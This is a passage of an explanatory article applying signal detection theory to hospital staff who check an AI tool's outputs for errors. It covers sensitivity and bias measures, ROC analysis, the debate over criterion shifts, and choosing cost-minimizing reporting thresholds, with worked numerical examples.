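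An even split requires more errors but fewer cases in total. To detect a difference of 0.5, each monitor would check 600 cases instead of 1,474. But the c from such a test may not apply to a job where errors are rare. If the hospital needs both measures, it can keep the error rate realistic and collect seeded errors over many shifts. At two errors per shift, collecting 134 would take 67 shifts. The resulting d′ would describe the monitor's average over those months, which may be what the hospital wants.

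### Combining results from several monitors

Calculating one d′ from the combined results of several monitors works only if the monitors are alike. The quick and reluctant monitors from the earlier example had d′ values of 1.70 and 1.64. Together they caught 145 of 200 errors (95 and 50) and flagged 53 of 200 sound readings (48 and 5), so the pooled rates are .725 and .265. These give a d′ of 1.23, well below that of either monitor, and a c of almost exactly 0, although the two monitors were biased in opposite directions.

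Pooling lowers the measured sensitivity because the ROC curve bows upward. The two monitors' results lie on nearly the same curve, and pooling them gives the point halfway along the straight line between them. This point is below their curve, on the curve of a less sensitive monitor. The same thing happens if one person's criterion shifts during a test and the tester combines all the responses.

Pooling can also make monitors look better than they are. Suppose the quick monitor checks 80 of 100 wrong readings and 20 of 100 sound ones, and the reluctant monitor checks the rest. Most of the wrong readings then go to the monitor who flags freely, while most of the sound ones go to the monitor who rarely flags anything. The pooled H is .86, the pooled F is about .14, and d′ is 2.18.

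Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise combining data only from people with comparable sensitivity and bias. However, a tester with enough data to show that people are comparable has little need to pool their data. The variance formula doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that everyone in the pool has the same d′ and c.

Calculating d′ for each monitor and averaging the results avoids this distortion. But each d′ is then estimated from a few errors, so it is noisy, and some values will depend on the correction for extreme rates. A plain average also gives a monitor who saw 10 errors as much weight as one who saw 100.

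### Estimating individuals and the group together

A hierarchical model avoids having to choose between pooling everyone and scoring everyone separately. It builds on probit regression, which for a single monitor gives the same answer as the calculation by hand. The regression predicts the probability that she flags a case:

probability of a flag = Φ(a + bx).

Here x is 1 for an error and 0 for a sound case, and Φ, the inverse of z, turns a distance back into a proportion. For a sound case the probability is Φ(a), which equals F, so a is z(F). For an error it is Φ(a + b), which equals H, so a + b is z(H). Therefore b is d′ and c is −(a + b/2). For the radiologist, a is −1.28 and b is 2.12, so c is again 0.22. If the analyst codes x as −½ for a sound case and ½ for an error, b is still d′ but a becomes −c.

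Vuorre (2017), in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, points out that calculating the measures by hand gives no indication of their uncertainty, and that any later analysis of the scores treats them as exact. Regression software reports the uncertainty along with the estimates. It can also test whether something else, such as training, changed a monitor's performance:

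probability of a flag = Φ(a + bx + gt + hxt),

where t is 0 before training and 1 afterwards, and x is again 0 or 1. The change in d′ is h, and the change in c is −(g + h/2). If training raised the radiologist's hit rate to .90 and left her false-alarm rate at .10, g would be 0 and h would be 0.44. Her d′ would rise by 0.44, and her c would fall from 0.22 to 0. An analyst who looked only at g would conclude that her bias hadn't changed.

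A hierarchical, or multilevel, model gives each monitor her own a and b and assumes that these vary around group averages. It estimates the averages, the spread between people and the individual values together. Each person's estimates move toward the group averages, and move further if her data are few.

As a simplified example, suppose that monitors at the hospital have an average d′ of 1.7, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between people. The radiologist's own results give an estimate of 2.12, with a standard error of 0.34. Weighting each source by its precision gives her own results a weight of .58, and her estimate becomes 1.94. Its standard error falls from 0.34 to 0.26 because the group's results carry some information about her. If her rates had come from 100 errors and 200 sound cases, the weight would be .82 and the estimate 2.05.

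The same mechanism deals with extreme rates. If a monitor has no false alarms, her own data allow any very low value of z(F), but her colleagues' results make some values more plausible than others, so her estimate stays finite without a correction. Many analysts fit these models by Bayesian methods, which also require them to state a range of plausible values before the data come in. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, considers this optional but convenient when data are sparse.

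Samara's example is speed dating, where each person judges several partners and several people judge each partner. Monitoring tests have the same structure if everyone checks the same cases. When 50 radiologists check 20 wrong readings, they give 1,000 responses, but to only 20 errors. If those errors happen to be easy to spot, all 50 radiologists will look good. An analysis that treats the 1,000 responses as independent can therefore understate the standard errors. To correct for this, the model can include a term for how suspicious each case tends to look, alongside the terms for each monitor. The standard errors will then better reflect the uncertainty in applying the results to other errors, which only a larger and more varied set of errors will reduce.

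*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory*, a 2009 article in Behavior Research Methods, describes R functions for both separate scores and multilevel models, and recommends multilevel models. This is good advice for a group of monitors with uneven or sparse data. With only three or four monitors, however, the data show little about how much people differ, and the estimates may depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

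Moving estimates toward the average reduces error across the group, but it will underrate an exceptional monitor and overrate a poor one if they have seen few errors. It also makes each person's score depend partly on her colleagues' results. An employer who uses the scores for certification or dismissal should also look at each person's own counts and interval, and should test for longer if the adjusted and unadjusted estimates would lead to different decisions.

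## Checking that the model fits the monitor

The model estimates two parameters, d′ and c, from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, so it fits perfectly however the monitor actually makes decisions. Suppose a radiologist notices 75% of wrong readings with certainty and flags a random 20% of everything else. Her hit rate is .80 and her false-alarm rate is .20, so her d′ is 1.68, the same as the balanced monitor's, although she has no criterion and her evidence has no overlapping distributions. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, point out that two rates are also too few to estimate lapses and guesses alongside sensitivity and bias. Testing the model requires more points on the monitor's ROC curve.

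### Tracing the curve

One way to get more points is to make the monitor change her criterion by having her check several similar sets of readings under different instructions, error rates or payoffs, such as a larger penalty for misses in one session and for false alarms in another. Each session adds one point but needs its own supply of errors, so the method takes a long time. Practice or fatigue may also change her sensitivity between sessions.

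Confidence ratings give several points from one session. The radiologist flags or passes each reading and then says how sure she is. Under signal detection theory, she has three criteria on the evidence scale instead of one. The tester computes H and F as if she had flagged only the readings she was sure were wrong, then adds the next category, and so on. The table gives invented results for 200 wrong and 200 sound readings.

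| Her rating | Wrong readings | Sound readings | H so far | F so far | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely wrong | 100 | 5 | .500 | .025 | 0.00 | −1.96 | 1.96 |
| Probably wrong | 58 | 27 | .790 | .160 | 0.81 | −0.99 | 1.80 |
| Probably sound | 31 | 68 | .945 | .500 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Surely sound | 11 | 100 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |

The bottom row adds no point, because by then everything counts as flagged. The other three rows come from the same person in the same session, yet d′ falls from 1.96 to 1.60 as the criterion becomes more lenient.

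### When the two kinds of case vary by different amounts

The formula for d′ assumes that errors and sound cases have the same standard deviation. They may not. An AI tool's errors can range from blatant to barely visible, which would spread their distribution more widely. To allow for this, keep the standard deviation of the sound cases at 1, and let the errors have mean μ and standard deviation σ. With the criterion at k, z(F) is still −k, but z(H) is now (μ − k)/σ. Substituting one into the other gives

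z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) z(F).

A plot of z(H) against z(F), called the z-transformed ROC or zROC, is a straight line if both distributions are normal. Its slope is the standard deviation of the evidence for sound cases divided by that for errors. If the slope is 1, the variances are equal and the intercept is d′. The best-fitting line through the radiologist's three points has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of 1.60, so the standard deviation of her evidence is about 1.2 times as large for wrong readings as for sound ones.

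Suppose the hospital collects only yes-or-no answers. In January it tells her to flag a reading only if she is sure it is wrong, and in June it tells her to flag anything she isn't sure is sound. Her d′ drops from 1.96 to 1.60. Only her criterion has moved, but the hospital might conclude that she has become worse at telling wrong readings from sound ones. If sound cases were more variable than wrong ones, a monitor would instead appear to lose sensitivity when she became stricter about flagging.

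Showing that a slope differs from 1 takes a lot of data. The best equal-variance curve fits the radiologist's ratings with a chi-square of about 2.3, well below the 6.0 needed to reject it at the 5% level. Five times as many cases in the same proportions would raise chi-square above 11, enough to reject the curve. The hospital therefore could not rule out equal variances with 200 readings of each kind, and a slope estimated from 20 seeded errors would be nearly useless.

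The tester also needs at least four rating categories to check the fit, and six are better if the monitor will use them all. Ratings in K categories supply 2(K − 1) independent proportions, and the unequal-variance model has K + 1 parameters (K − 1 criteria, μ and σ), which leaves K − 3 degrees of freedom to test the fit. With only three categories, the tester can estimate the slope but can't check whether the line is straight.

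Even when the variances are equal, a criterion shift can look like a loss of sensitivity if false alarms are very rare. If a monitor with a true d′ of 3 moves her criterion from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of the sound cases, her hit rate falls from .50 to .31. Among 200 sound cases she will probably make no false alarms either time, so the log-linear correction gives her the same F of .0025 in both tests. Her estimated d′ therefore falls from about 2.8 to 2.3, although her true d′ hasn't changed. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that most studies of long watches have this problem. Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that they had overlooked important aspects of existing theory. A tester can avoid the problem by including enough sound cases to produce some false alarms.

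### d_a and the area under the curve

If the slope s is known, the tester can replace d′ with

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s z(F)].

The index d_a is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It equals d′ when s is 1. The radiologist's d_a is between 1.75 and 1.77 at all three cut-offs, so it barely changes with her criterion. The area under the ROC curve is Φ(d_a/√2), or .89.

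The tester can also measure the area without assuming normal distributions, by joining the points with straight lines and adding up the area beneath them. This gives .87 for the radiologist, which is slightly low because straight lines cut below a bowed curve. The shortfall is larger with fewer points.

The area summarizes the whole curve, including parts that the hospital will never use. If errors are rare and every flag takes a senior doctor's time, only the left end matters, where false alarms are few. Two monitors whose curves cross can have the same area and very different hit rates at that end. A hospital in this position should also report H at the false-alarm rate it can accept.

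Calculating d_a or the area under the curve from a single pair of rates requires an assumption about the curve's shape. In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) try to get around this by using response times, which a computer can record without extra work from the monitor.

### A′ and B″

Many researchers have instead used A′ for sensitivity and B″ for bias, often describing them as nonparametric, meaning free of assumptions about the distributions. When H is at least as large as F, the formulas are

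A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)].

A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point. The balanced monitor's point is at H = .80 and F = .20. If her ROC curve passes through that point and bends only one way, the area under it must be between .80 and .95. A′ is the middle of that range, .875, but choosing the middle is an assumption about the shape of the curve. Macmillan and Creelman (1996) and Pastore and colleagues (2003) criticized the "nonparametric" label for A′. Gyles and colleagues cite both papers in noting that guesses made during lapses violate the assumptions behind both A′ and d′.

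The three monitors from the first section are about equally able, but A′ is .875 for the balanced monitor, .85 for the quick one and .84 for the reluctant one. If the balanced monitor became so strict that she flagged only 1% of sound readings, she would catch 26% of the wrong ones and her A′ would fall to .80, even though her d′ would not change. B″ has a similar weakness to β. With c fixed at −0.5, B″ changes from −.30 when d′ is 1 to −.71 when d′ is 3.

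These calculations assume the equal-variance model is true, so they don't prove that d′ is right and A′ wrong. They do show that A′ relies on a different model, which its users seldom state or test. A′ is convenient because it usually remains finite when H is 1 or F is 0, but a finite value hides the lack of data instead of correcting it.

### Whether the criterion really moves

Ratings and zROCs still rely on the assumption that a monitor who wants to report less often raises her criterion. Balakrishnan (1998) challenged this assumption in *Measures and interpretations of vigilance performance*. Researchers had generally held that people on watch adopt a strict criterion when signals are rare and make it stricter as time passes. Nearly all of the evidence came from β, a measure that presupposes the criterion. Balakrishnan used an analysis without the theory's technical assumptions and concluded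 that the criterion was never biased toward either answer, even with rare signals and long watches.

The reluctant monitor, for example, has a β of 3.9. If she has a strict criterion, she passes some readings even though the evidence is up to 3.9 times more likely under an error than under a sound reading. Her least confident passes should come from just below the criterion, so the share of wrong readings that she passes with her lowest confidence rating should be nearly four times the share of sound readings that she passes with that rating. If the ratio is close to 1 instead, she seems to be passing readings only when the evidence favors passing them.

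*Decision criteria do not shift* (Balakrishnan and MacDonald, 2008) reports ratios close to 1 in visual experiments where one kind of stimulus was nine times as common as the other. Observers were right about the common kind over 30 percentage points more often than about the rare kind, which looks like a strong bias, but the ratio for their least confident answers in favor of the common kind was .93 (based on 655 answers). The shape of the rating ROC also changed with the base rate, which cannot result from moving a criterion along fixed distributions.

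Balakrishnan and MacDonald favor sequential-sampling models, in which people gather evidence over time and stop when they have enough for one answer. A monitor who expects sound readings would need less evidence to pass a reading than to flag it, and her bias would be this difference in when she stops looking. Such models would also explain why slow answers in these experiments are often less accurate than fairly fast ones, since they include the cases where the evidence never became clear.

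Defenders of the criterion replied that it may shift and also be unsteady. Weidemann and Mueller (2008), in *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts*, describe a model in which the criterion varies from trial to trial and the boundaries between confidence ratings vary even more. The least confident answers then come from a wide range of evidence, which can hide a shift. Balakrishnan and MacDonald had already tested this explanation on trials without ratings. They sorted 12,000 answers in each condition by response time and again found ratios near 1. Weidemann and Mueller then generated response times at random, with slightly more variation for wrong answers than for right ones. These times reproduced the main pattern, which is therefore weak evidence that the criterion stayed still.

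Balakrishnan and MacDonald object that the simulation's ratios approached 1 only on the side of the more common answer, and that nothing in the theory explains the difference in variation. Weidemann and Mueller conclude only that the evidence is "not sufficient to categorically reject" a shifting criterion, and say they are not defending all of signal detection theory. Kornbrot (2006), in *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice*, addressed the same challenge by comparing the older measures with Balakrishnan's and adding new area-based measures of bias. But Balakrishnan and MacDonald say this work did not show that any signal detection model could fit their data.

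Both sides accept that people report signals less often when signals are rare, but they dispute how this happens. So c still describes how readily someone reports a signal, but it is less certain that it gives the location of a cutoff in the monitor's mind. Ashby and Wenger, in *Statistical Decision Theory*, write that signal detection theory is still by far the dominant model of its kind. None of its critics in this dispute has offered a replacement that a hospital could calculate from a table of hits and false alarms.

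An unsteady criterion also lowers the measured d′. In *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, Benjamin, Diaz and Wee challenge the usual assumption that people place the criterion without noise. If its position varies normally from case to case with a standard deviation of v, the measured value is the true d′ divided by √(1 + v²). A monitor with a true d′ of 1.68 would score 1.50 if v were 0.5, and 1.19 if v were 1. A low score may therefore reflect inconsistent standards rather than poor discrimination, in which case a clear written rule about what to report might help her more than sharper images. Showing her the same readings twice would reveal how inconsistent her responses are, but not whether her impression of the readings or her standard had changed.

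### Whether sensitivity and bias are independent

Bustamante (2007), in *The A-B Signal Detection Theory Model*, raised a different objection, with human monitoring of automation in mind. Twenty people listened for a target tone 5, 10 or 15 Hz higher than a 500 Hz baseline. The target occurred on 10%, 50% or 90% of trials, and listeners gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each mistake. As the tones became easier to tell apart, how often the target occurred had less effect on c. Bustamante concluded that detection and response are not independent processes, contrary to Green and Swets's claim.

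But signal detection theory predicts this result. When all mistakes are equally serious, the most accurate policy is to set β equal to the odds against a target, which are 9 to 1 when targets make up 10% of trials. Since ln β = c × d′, the best c is ln 9 divided by d′, which shrinks as d′ grows.

| Difference between tones | Average d′ | Best c with 10% targets | Observed c with 10% targets |
|---|---|---|---|
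| 5 Hz | 1.56 | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| 10 Hz | 2.92 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 15 Hz | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The listeners moved in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. The log-linear correction for extreme rates probably also affected the results. In a session of 100 trials, the correction alone would give a listener who made no mistakes a c of +0.43 with about 10 targets and −0.43 with 90.

In signal detection theory, d′ and c are independent in the sense that a monitor with any d′ could have any c. People may still take into account how well they can discriminate when they choose a criterion. In a simulation of 100,000 random pairs of H and F, Bustamante found that d′ and c appeared to be independent.

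Bustamante nevertheless recommends two simpler measures, accuracy a = ½(H + 1 − F) and bias b = ½(H + F), because they require no evidence scale and no correction for extreme rates. However, the value of a limits the values b can take. If a is .90, b must be between .40 and .60, and if a is 1, b must be .50. Bias measured by b will therefore appear to shrink as accuracy improves, whatever the monitor is doing. The accuracy measure a is the share of correct decisions in an evenly split test, so it is higher for the balanced monitor than for the quick and reluctant ones, despite their nearly identical d′. The measures are easy to explain to managers, but they do not separate ability from willingness to report.

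### Which checks to run and what to report

1. Collect ratings on at least four levels, after the monitor has flagged or passed the case, and record response times. If ratings would disrupt the job, collect them in a separate session or test the monitor under three or more different instructions. Check that the tester's cases really are either errors or sound, since graded errors need a different method.

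2. Plot z(H) against z(F) for each monitor. Estimate the line by maximum likelihood, because an ordinary regression line ignores the error in z(F) and the overlap between successive points. Compare the fit with the slope fixed at 1 and with the slope free, and give the interval for the slope.

3. If the line is straight and the interval is narrow and includes 1, report d′ and c. If the slope clearly differs from 1, report d_a, the slope, and H and F at the monitor's actual criterion. If the interval is too wide to tell, say so, and recalculate sensitivity with slopes of 0.8 and 1.25 to see whether the conclusion changes.

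4. If the points don't form a line, leave out d′ and report the area under the joined points with the raw rates. Then look for a cause, such as a mixture of easy and hard errors, a change in the monitor's standard partway through, or lapses, which can keep the hit rate below 1 however lenient she becomes.

5. Before attributing a difference between two conditions to the criterion, plot the ratings from both. If the points lie on one curve, a criterion shift is enough to explain the difference. If the curves separate or cross, report both curves and do not describe the change as pure bias.

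6. Calculate c separately for the first and second halves of the test. If it has moved, score the halves separately, since combining them would lower d′.

Sometimes the only data are old records with one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per monitor. The tester can still report d′ and c, provided the report states that they rest on an untested assumption of equal variances. Comparing two monitors doesn't require this assumption if one has both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate, and the differences are larger than chance would produce. That monitor did the job better whatever the shape of the curves. If both of one monitor's rates are higher, the ranking depends on the model, and the tester should collect ratings before deciding who is better.

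## Choosing how readily a monitor should report

A hospital that knows a monitor's sensitivity still has to decide how readily she should report. CREATE (2022), a homeland-security research center, observes that even a very accurate algorithm for scoring the danger posed by air passengers needs a threshold. The best threshold for the monitor depends on how common errors are and on the value of each outcome.

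### The rule that minimizes expected cost

Suppose a monitor has examined an output, and the evidence leaves a probability p that it is wrong. Let V_H and V_CR be the values of a hit and a correct rejection, and C_M and C_FA the costs of a miss and a false alarm. If she reports the output, the expected value is pV_H − (1 − p)C_FA. If she passes it, the expected value is (1 − p)V_CR − pC_M. Reporting is therefore better when

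p / (1 − p) > (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M).

The left side is the odds that the output is wrong, given the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, these equal the odds before she looked, P(error)/P(sound), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. So she should report when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β* = [P(sound) / P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)].

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. When the two distributions have equal variances, ln β = c × d′, so the best criterion is

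c* = ln β* / d′.

Each term in the cost ratio is the difference between the cost of getting a case wrong and the cost of getting it right. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, illustrate this with estimates from screening for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159, but a detected one still cost $4,361, so missing a case added only $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63, a difference of $105. With 12% of patients affected, β* was 0.43. Using the full $6,159 and $168 instead would give 0.20 and set the criterion too low. Likewise, if nobody can correct an error after the monitor reports it, a hit is worth little more than a miss, and the monitor should need much stronger evidence before interrupting anyone.

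β* is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. A tester with confidence ratings can find that point without assuming normal distributions, by working out the total cost at each cut-off and choosing the lowest.

### A worked example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose a hospital's AI tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and a monitor with a d′ of 1.7 checks them all. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs 20, and correct responses are worth 0, β* is 99 × 1/20, or 4.95. Dividing its natural logarithm, 1.60, by 1.7 gives a c* of 0.94. The table shows this case and others in which misses cost more or the monitor is more sensitive.

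| d′ | Cost of a miss | β* | c* | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms | Reports that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 20 | 4.95 | 0.94 | 46 | 363 | 11% | 1,435 |
| 1.7 | 100 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 80 | 1,970 | 4% | 3,930 |
| 3.0 | 20 | 4.95 | 0.53 | 83 | 208 | 29% | 542 |
| 3.0 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 93 | 666 | 12% | 1,330 |

In the first row, the monitor misses more than half of the errors, even though her criterion is the best one for her sensitivity. With a neutral criterion, she would catch 80 errors but raise about 1,960 false alarms, for a total cost of about 2,350. That is more than the 2,000 that the 100 misses would cost with no monitor at all, but someone who saw only the hit rates would still prefer the neutral criterion.

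A low hit rate alone therefore does not show that a monitor trusts the AI too much. Peh and colleagues apply the same formula to people who check AI output, and define over-reliance and reflexive suspicion relative to c*, the criterion that suits the stakes. When the signal is an error, an over-reliant monitor has a c above c* and an overly suspicious one has a c below it. (Peh and colleagues call the over-reliant criterion "too lenient", presumably because it is lenient toward the AI.) A monitor with a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0.94 would have a suitable criterion if misses cost 20, but would be much too reluctant to report errors if they cost 100.

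The total cost also shows what monitoring is worth. At the lower cost of a miss, the monitor saves 565 units compared with no monitoring, or about 0.06 per output. If having her check an output costs more than that, the hospital would do better to leave the outputs unchecked or have her check only the riskier ones. Raising her d′ to 3 would save a further 893 units, so the hospital should pay no more than that for the training or better displays needed to achieve it.

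A monitor who becomes better at discriminating may raise more false alarms. If each miss carries a loss of 20, a monitor with a d′ of 0.5 should report almost nothing, and she raises only about 3 false alarms. As her d′ rises to about 1.8, more of the evidence becomes strong enough to act on, and the ideal number of false alarms rises to about 364 before falling. Kaivanto and Steel show that this pattern holds whenever β* is not 1. A hospital that trains a weak monitor may therefore see more false alarms even though the training has worked.

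### Why most reports can be wrong

The share of reports that are right, or their predictive value, is

predictive value = P(error)H / [P(error)H + P(sound)F].

At the first criterion in the table, the monitor is nearly 13 times as likely to report a wrong output as a sound one. But sound outputs are 99 times as common as wrong ones, so only 46 of her 409 reports are correct.

She should start reporting at a probability of error even lower than this 11%. Because a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a report is worthwhile whenever the output has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being wrong, or about 4.8%. The predictive value is higher because it averages over all her reports, including those with much stronger evidence of an error. If a manager insisted that half of her reports be right, she would have to be so strict that she caught only 6 or 7 errors in 100.

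Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening in the early 1990s at a company where about 3 in 1,000 employees had the virus. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the more conclusive confirmatory test still had only a 13% chance of being infected, so six out of seven such diagnoses would have been wrong. A proposed detector of plastic explosives in luggage had a hit rate of .95 and a false-alarm rate of .05, yet analysts expected it to produce 5 million false positives for each true positive. These figures imply that about 1 bag in 95 million contained explosives. At that setting, the detector would be worth using only if missing a bomb were more than 5 million times as bad as searching a bag unnecessarily.

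The best criterion can vary greatly between places that use the same test. Kaivanto and Steel consider a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1 and treat a false alarm as 1/400 as bad as a miss.

| Population | Cases per 100,000 | β* | Best hit rate | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 5.00 | about 14% | about 2% |
| Romania | 118 | 2.12 | about 40% | about 10% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 870 | 0.28 | about 96% | about 78% |

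Organizations often keep one threshold even when base rates differ. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers set the thresholds of HIV tests when laboratories used them to screen donated blood, and kept the same thresholds when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If all mistakes were equally harmful, β* would be over 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors.

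### Accuracy and miss targets

Rare errors also make overall accuracy a poor guide. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, notes that if 5% of patients have a disease, a doctor who ignores the evidence and always says it is absent is right 95% of the time. In the hospital's example, a monitor who never reports anything is 99% accurate, while the ideal monitor in the first row is 95.8% accurate. Maximizing accuracy means treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. With that goal, the monitor would report about five outputs in 10,000 and catch 3 of the 100 errors.

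People who are equally accurate can also differ greatly in the kinds of mistakes they make. Metz compares two tests given to the same 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. The first finds 140 of them and raises 100 false alarms. The second finds 80 and raises 40 false alarms. Both are 87% accurate, but the first is better if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, and the second is better if a false alarm does more harm.

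A target for misses alone is not enough, because a monitor can meet it by raising many false alarms. The monitor with a d′ of 1.7 could catch 95% of errors by reporting nearly half of all cases, which would produce about 4,730 false alarms. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to supply such systems.

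If an organization sets no policy, its monitors have to set their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy-current displays. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to almost 1. Differences in ability between bases caused some of the variation, but Swets and colleagues conclude that nobody was controlling the technicians' thresholds. They add that weighing lives against dollars seems to favor a lenient threshold for cracks in aircraft wings, but cracks are so rare that even a moderate threshold can produce an unworkable number of false alarms.

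### When the error rate is unknown

The formula requires the proportion of outputs that are wrong, which the hospital may not know. The next table shows what happens if the true rate is 1% and a miss costs 20, but the hospital chooses the criterion using a different rate.

| Assumed error rate | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 8 | 1,860 |
| 0.5% | 31 | 137 | 1,520 |
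| 1% (correct) | 46 | 363 | 1,435 |
| 2% | 63 | 834 | 1,580 |
| 10% | 91 | 3,480 | 3,670 |

Misjudging the error rate by a factor of two raises the cost only 6–10% above the minimum, but assuming a rate ten times too high makes having a monitor cost more than having none. This could happen if a monitor learned her criterion in a test where 10% of cases were errors and kept using it at work, where errors are a tenth as common.

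A rough estimate is therefore often good enough. If experts check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and find 10 errors, the 95% interval for the true error rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. Estimating the error rate from the number of reports is less reliable when errors are rare, because nearly all reports are then false alarms. A small mistake in the estimated false-alarm rate can then double or triple the apparent error rate.

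A single average may also conceal differences between groups. Kaivanto and Steel cite a study that found tuberculosis 15 times as common in Rio de Janeiro's state prisons as in the state's general population. They argue that applying the general population's threshold to prisoners can amount to valuing their lives less, because it leaves more of their cases undetected than the costs justify. Likewise, if an AI tool makes more mistakes on children's scans, the monitor should need less evidence to report a mistake on a child's scan. An alarm or a second opinion also changes the best criterion, because it changes the odds of a mistake.

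### When people disagree about costs

People may disagree far more about how bad each kind of error is than about error rates. Swets and colleagues describe a survey in which directors of AIDS counseling and testing centers said when they would talk to a patient about reduced life expectancy. A quarter would do so once the probability of infection exceeded .15, but half would wait until it reached .95. A threshold of .15 makes sense if a needless conversation is about a sixth as bad as a missed one, and a threshold of .95 if it is 19 times as bad. These ratios differ by a factor of more than 100.

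How readily a monitor should report also depends on whose interests count. The 1/400 ratio in the tuberculosis example came from a 1971 study that asked physicians about the value of correct diagnoses, including benefits to patients and society and to the physician's own self-esteem, reputation and fee. A hospital, its patients and its insurer could each give a different ratio for the same test.

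If the disagreement is moderate, a compromise can add fairly little to each group's total cost. Suppose one group at the hospital sets the cost of a miss at 20 and another sets it at 100. Choosing the criterion for a cost of 45 would leave each group with a total cost about 13–14% above its own minimum. If the hospital adopted one group's criterion instead, the other group's total would be 46–65% above its minimum.

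Any threshold implies some weighting of harms against benefits, though some organizations would rather not put a number on harm. Swets and colleagues note that no court has ever said how many safe people should be hospitalized to prevent the release of one violent patient. They argue that stating the weighting openly lets others criticize and improve it, which is a good reason to publish the assumed weights, even if they are rough. Publishing them does not make them correct, and a precise β* can give the false impression that experts have settled a moral question.

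### Limited review time and harms that do not add up

The formula treats each report as a separate decision with a fixed cost, but reviewers can handle only a limited number of reports. Suppose the hospital's experts can review only 200 reports per 10,000 outputs, but the monitor sends them 409. If they review the first 200 that arrive, they will find about 23 errors. If the monitor ranks her reports by how suspicious the outputs look and the experts review the top 200, they will find about 34. When ranking is impossible, she can get the same result by raising her criterion until she makes only 200 reports.

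Each false alarm may also do more harm as false alarms become more frequent. Swets and colleagues report that a single aircraft circling a busy airport after a wind-shear alarm can strain air traffic control for several hours. A second such alarm in the same hour could do more harm than the first, so treating every false alarm as equally harmful would understate the damage from a lenient criterion.

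Errors also vary in seriousness, so the average cost of a miss can be misleading. Suppose a miss costs 110 in the 10% of outputs that concern emergencies and 10 in the rest. If errors are equally common in both groups, the average is still 20. But if the monitor uses a separate criterion for each group, the total cost falls from 1,435 to about 1,160. She would catch 82% of the errors in emergencies and 31% of the others.

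Sometimes the value of one hit depends on the others. If five wrong outputs come from the same fault, catching one may let engineers fix them all. If a monitor catches 46% of errors and her chances of catching each one are independent, she has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five, so her low hit rate is less worrying for repeated faults.

Later hits can't make up for a single miss that leads to an irreversible disaster. Minimizing expected cost treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units as equal to a certain loss of 1 unit, and an organization may reasonably reject that equivalence. Kaivanto and Steel point to alternatives that allow for attitudes to risk, but these require even more judgments about values.

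### Expected cost or fixed limits

An organization that can't agree on how bad each kind of mistake is can limit the rate of one and minimize the other. Swets and colleagues suggest this approach, which comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, when people can say that a false-alarm rate of, for example, .10 is acceptable but anything higher is not. The monitor still reports when the likelihood ratio is high enough, but the limit determines the cutoff. The table applies several limits to the monitor with a d′ of 1.7 and an error rate of 1%. Its last column gives the number of false alarms that one miss would have to equal in harm for each policy to be the best choice.

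| Limit | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 27 | 99 | 8 |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 52 | 495 | 26 |
| Miss rate of 20% | 80 | 1,930 | 98 |
| Miss rate of 5% | 95 | 4,730 | 380 |

Fixed limits are easy to write into a contract, and an inspector can check them with seeded errors without knowing how often errors occur in normal work. But a fixed limit implies a different cost of a miss when the error rate changes. A 5% limit on false alarms implies that a miss costs 26 times as much as a false alarm when 1% of outputs are wrong, but about 260 times as much when 0.1% are wrong and 2.3 times as much when 10% are. Kaivanto and Steel make the same point about the .05 significance level in science. They add that the implied costs would justify a threshold but may not be why people chose it.

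When a monitor works at a fixed false-alarm limit, any gain in sensitivity goes to catching more errors, and none goes to reducing false alarms. If her d′ rises to 3 and the hospital keeps the 5% limit, she will catch 91 errors but still raise 495 false alarms. It would be better for her to catch 83 errors and raise only 208 false alarms if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital limits both misses and false alarms, there may be no criterion that satisfies both limits.

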